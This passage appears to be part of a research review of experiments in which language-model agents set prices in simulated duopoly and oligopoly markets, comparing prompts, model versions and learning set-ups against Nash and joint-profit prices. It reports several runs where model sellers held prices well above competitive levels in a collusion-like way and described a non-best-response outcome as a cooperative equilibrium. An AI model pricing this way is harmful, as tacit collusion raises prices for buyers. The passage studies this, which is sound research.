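Keppo and colleagues brought two sellers close to the Nash price of 1.47 by telling them to ignore future profit or by hiding one seller's past prices from the other. When both sellers were told to put zero weight on next period's profit, they settled at 1.47, and runs ended after an average of 159 periods. When just one ignored future profit, they reached only 1.62. When both valued future profit but one couldn't see the other's past prices, they reached 1.58.

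The second was changing the model's input and output. In Bichler and colleagues' alternative set-up, the model receives a summary every 25 or 50 periods of how much the seller has sold and earned at each of its own prices, but it doesn't receive the rival's prices. It returns a probability for each of 21 possible prices, and the program uses these probabilities to draw the seller's prices until the next summary.

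In ten runs of 2,000 periods at each summary interval, two such sellers in Bertrand's market ended near the Nash prices. Bichler and colleagues say that prices fell rapidly but not how long they took to settle. With a summary every 25 periods, each seller consulted the model only 80 times per run. When Bichler and colleagues simulated markets with only bandit and reinforcement learners, the sellers took between 100,000 and 10 million periods to settle near the Nash prices.

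The language model can be faster than a standard bandit algorithm because it can use the order of prices. In Bertrand's market, a seller that won every buyer at 0.20 would also have won them at 0.15, and one that sold nothing at 0.20 would also have sold nothing at 0.25. A standard bandit algorithm treats the prices as unrelated, so it has to test each one.

Bichler and colleagues could reproduce most of this behaviour with a simple rule under which a seller mostly repeats its recent prices, favours those that earned well, and rarely tries anything higher. A model can therefore approach the Nash price without predicting what its rival will do.

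The set-up was changed one feature at a time in a logit duopoly, with five runs per version, to find out which change mattered most. Asking the model for probabilities instead of a single price left prices at about the joint-profit level. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the price position, as did replacing the full record with a summary. Making all the changes together lowered the price position to 13%.

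Hiding a rival's prices from a seller doesn't help in every market, though. In one run, only one of the two sellers could see its rival's prices. The seller that couldn't learned from its own profits that it could keep selling at high prices, and the market price averaged 0.26.

### Wording, run length and model versions

Small changes of wording can affect prices more than instructions that seem more important. When Fish and colleagues added to their second prompt that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, the average price over 12 runs was 1.685, compared with 1.689 without the addition. This mild preference had almost no effect, whereas Keppo and colleagues' instruction to ignore the future removed the whole markup above the Nash price.

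Keppo and colleagues also told sellers to avoid collusion, this time using OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with five runs per version. The instruction stopped the high prices, but prices fell to about 1.04, which is close to cost and far below the Nash price.

The runs are also short. In a 300-period trial, Lee found almost the same outcomes in periods 151–200 as in periods 251–300, which suggests that 200 periods are enough for models that settle. But the trial showed that ending runs early would have missed late price changes. Keppo and colleagues end their runs as soon as prices have stayed close for 100 periods, so their settled prices might have changed if the runs had continued.

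Results for one model often don't carry over to another. Fish and colleagues did their first runs with GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. In 2026 they ran the first prompt wording 21 times with GPT-5.2. Prices averaged 1.79, still well above Nash. The profit gain was only about 43%, whereas GPT-4 had come close to the joint maximum.

In Keppo and colleagues' duopoly, two patient GPT-5-mini sellers charged 2.31, above the price that maximizes joint profit, while sellers using the DeepSeek model charged 1.80. Newer versions of a model do not always come closer to equilibrium. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), OpenAI models faced a quantity-setting rival that played its Nash strategy, and GPT-4 converged more reliably and in fewer periods than GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. Lee expects the ranking of the four models to be outdated soon, because companies replace their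 models every few months.

### Best responses or habit?

Some of the steady prices are not best responses. In four of Lee's 20 runs with Gemini sellers, all four sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00 and earned 0.034 each per period. According to the demand formula, a seller that cut its price to 1.79 while the others stayed at 3.00 would have earned 0.54, about 16 times as much. The threat of a return to Nash prices can't explain why no seller cut its price, because each would earn 0.08 at Nash prices, more than twice what it earned at 3.00. The models' notes nevertheless describe this outcome as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

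Sellers can also get stuck at prices that are too low. Two GPT-5-mini sellers told to consider only current profit settled at a price of 1.05. Either could have more than tripled its profit by charging about 1.33 while the other stayed at 1.05.

High prices that are less extreme are harder to classify. In Lee's all-Claude markets, the average price was 1.91. A seller that cut its price to 1.54 while the others stayed at 1.91 would have earned about 50% more in that period. But if its rivals then charged the Nash price forever, the cut wouldn't raise its total profit, provided it valued profit one period later at 47% or more of profit now.

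But the sellers rarely retaliated. After period 30, when a rival newly undercut a Claude seller, that seller cut its own price in the next period only 18% of the time. Gemini sellers did so 22% of the time. Many of these undercuts were probably only a cent or two, so the sellers might respond more strongly to a large one.

In Fish and colleagues' duopolies, when a seller's price was lower by 1, its rival's next price was lower by about 0.10 under the first wording and by 0.02 under the second. They see signs of reward and punishment in this, but following a rival's cut isn't evidence of punishment, because a seller that simply best responded in this market would cut its price by about 0.4 in response.

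Their evidence that models try to avoid price wars is stronger. The researchers reset runs to an earlier period and replaced the model's notes with one sentence. The next price rose by 0.039 on average when the sentence was about avoiding a price war, and fell by 0.038 when it recommended undercutting. The notes therefore affect prices, but this doesn't establish that a rival would have started a price war.

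To test what happens when a rival undercuts a language model's high prices, Bichler and colleagues paired Gemini 3 Flash with a learning algorithm that could work out what every price would have earned. The algorithm stayed one or two price steps below the model and collected 71% of the two sellers' combined profit over 300 periods. The model kept its price high for about 200 periods before lowering it, and both prices then fell to about 0.19. Its high price was therefore not a best response to this rival.

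None of these experiments calculates the most profitable long-run plan against a language-model seller, though Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did this for Q-learners. Bichler and colleagues leave that test to later work and don't describe their steady prices as equilibria. Researchers could possibly run such a test with Fish and colleagues' method of resetting a run, by trying many plans from the same point and observing how the rival responds.
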